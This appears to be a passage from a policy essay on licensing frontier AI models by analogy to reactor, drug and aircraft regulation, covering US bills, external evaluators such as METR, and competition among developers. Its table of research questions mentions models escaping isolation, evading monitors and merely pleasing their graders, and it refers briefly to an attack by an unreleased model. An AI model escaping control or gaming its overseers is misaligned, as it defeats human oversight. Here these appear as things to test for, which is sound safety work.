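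*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed under the White House accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before the criteria for passing are settled.

Congress might go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar about a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. Cruz spoke mainly of biological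 and nuclear threats, so the bill may contain little about alignment.

Even this draft lets the developer release a model unless the government intervenes, whereas a drug company may not sell a drug until the FDA approves it. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would put more of the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because no one can yet show much about whether a model is aligned or misaligned, this rule would allow the release of nearly every model whose safety was uncertain.

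The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, the strictest published proposal, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the requirement covers use as well as release, it could apply to models that a company does not release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The institute notes that no federal law yet requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release.

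In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Officials can evidently act quickly. But export law was not written for judging safety arguments, so a company can't learn from that law what evidence to prepare if it wants to avoid such an order.

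### An alignment plan under the reactor rule

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to train a model that it expects to do most of the company's AI research. It applies for permission under a version of 10 CFR 50.35(a) adapted to AI, and the regulator has to make the same four findings as the NRC.

First, the company would have to describe the design and its main safety features, which it could do today. The application would cover the size of the training run, the tasks and rewards, the tools the model will get, how the company will isolate and monitor the model, and who can stop the run. The company would also have to propose its own safety criteria, because no accepted ones exist.

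The second finding concerns information that can reasonably wait for the final report. Test results for the finished model can wait, but the company needs evidence about isolation before the model gets tools. A regulator could make this finding today if the company correctly classified each missing item as one that can wait or one that can't.

Under the third, the company must name the safety features that need research and describe a programme reasonably designed to settle the questions about them. Its list might begin as follows (the thresholds are made up).

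| Open question | Research | Result that would count as failure | Could this research settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the monitors catch harmful actions? | Plant known attacks among ordinary work | Monitors miss more than 1 in 1,000 | Mostly, for attacks like those planted |
| Does the isolation hold? | Have experts and older models try to escape | Any escape | For models no better at hacking than the testers |
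| Does the model just try to please its grader? | Give copies opposite beliefs about what the grader wants | Behaviour differs by more than 5 points | In part; it could rule out one wrong aim |
| Will alignment methods that work on weaker models work on this one? | Repeat the same tests on models of increasing size | Results get worse with size | No; researchers disagree about what the trend would show |

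A regulator could accept the first two programmes today and perhaps the third, which builds on the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. It could not make the finding for the last row, because Christiano and Yudkowsky would disagree about whether a trend in weaker models was evidence at all.

The fourth finding requires reasonable assurance that the company will answer these questions in time and can then run the model without undue risk to the public. Suppose the regulator thinks each of the four questions has a 90% chance of being settled by the deadline, and that the chances are independent. The chance of settling all four is

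0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

This is already a doubtful basis for reasonable assurance, and 90% is much too high for the last question. The deadline is also short. TerraPower has almost five years to settle its question about the heat exchangers, while AI companies train new models within months and are speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

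The answer would differ if the company wanted to train a model only slightly stronger than its current one. The regulator might find, as METR did for the July models, that the new model would be too weak to cause a catastrophe. It could then make the fourth finding without alignment being solved. Nobody could honestly make that finding today for a model that might outwit its monitors. The AEC's commissioners made it in 1956 out of optimism, and an AI regulator would be under similar pressure.

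To meet this standard, an alignment plan would also need to specify what the company will do if a result in the third column occurs, and commit the company to explaining afterwards where it departed from the plan and why, as aircraft software developers do. The companies' documents mostly lack these two parts.

### No regulator has the expertise

Most of the people best able to judge these applications work for the companies that would submit them. The AEC had the same problem when it began licensing private reactors, and relied on a committee of outside experts. The committee's report on the Detroit reactor was better than the decision the commissioners then made.

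Outside evaluators of AI already do some of this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside human control. Anthropic also revised its February report in response to METR's criticism. A regulator could hire such evaluators or pay for their reviews.

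These evaluators lack power. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The NRC handles this concern by reading trade secrets in confidence. A regulator for AI could do the same, and unlike METR it could refuse permission if a company withheld information.

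The harder version of the objection is that nobody has the expertise. Ajeya Cotra of METR comes close to this view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that the companies' claims are too vague to verify or refute. It is therefore too early to talk of auditing. Cotra wants outside investigators to behave like scientists, inventing ways to test hypotheses about risk and publishing the evidence, so that others can judge both the investigators and the companies.

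This is a good argument against asking a new agency to certify that models are aligned, but a much weaker one against requiring plans and evidence, because a plan with precise claims and failure criteria would give Cotra's investigators something to test. Publication also matters, because outsiders can't tell whether a regulator has judged well if it reads the important evidence in private. People around Lagoona Beach were in that position until the AEC released its committee's report.

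The FAA's reliance on Boeing's engineers in certifying the 737 MAX is a warning against the tempting shortcut of borrowing experts from AI companies.

### Rivals would not be bound

A developer that has to wait for permission may lose to one that doesn't. Companies give this as a reason for weakening their own promises. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company offered to go first, and nobody defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

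Competition among companies in one country is a reason to make the requirement a law. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A voluntary promise puts the company that keeps it at a disadvantage, while a legal requirement burdens all of them roughly equally. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but none of them can get an aircraft to market a year sooner by skipping certification.

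Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A government can apply its rules to anyone who wants to sell in its market, as the FDA does with foreign drugs. This works well for products, but it doesn't cover a model that a foreign company or army trains and uses at home. Covering those models would take an agreement between governments and a way to verify compliance, and neither exists.

How far a requirement would set a country back against its rivals depends on what the law demands. Writing a plan and gathering evidence take some staff time and reveal some information, but they need not delay anything. A country could require these alone without falling far behind. Making developers wait for approval can delay them by months or years. A government can justify that delay while rivals carry on only if it believes its own developers might lose control of the model, in which case building it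 first would be no advantage. Someone who thinks this risk is small, or that a rival's model would be much more dangerous, will think the delay unjustified. The history of aircraft, reactors and drugs can't settle this dispute, because a country that licensed them more slowly than its neighbours lost some trade and some treatments but could catch up later, which may not be true of AI.
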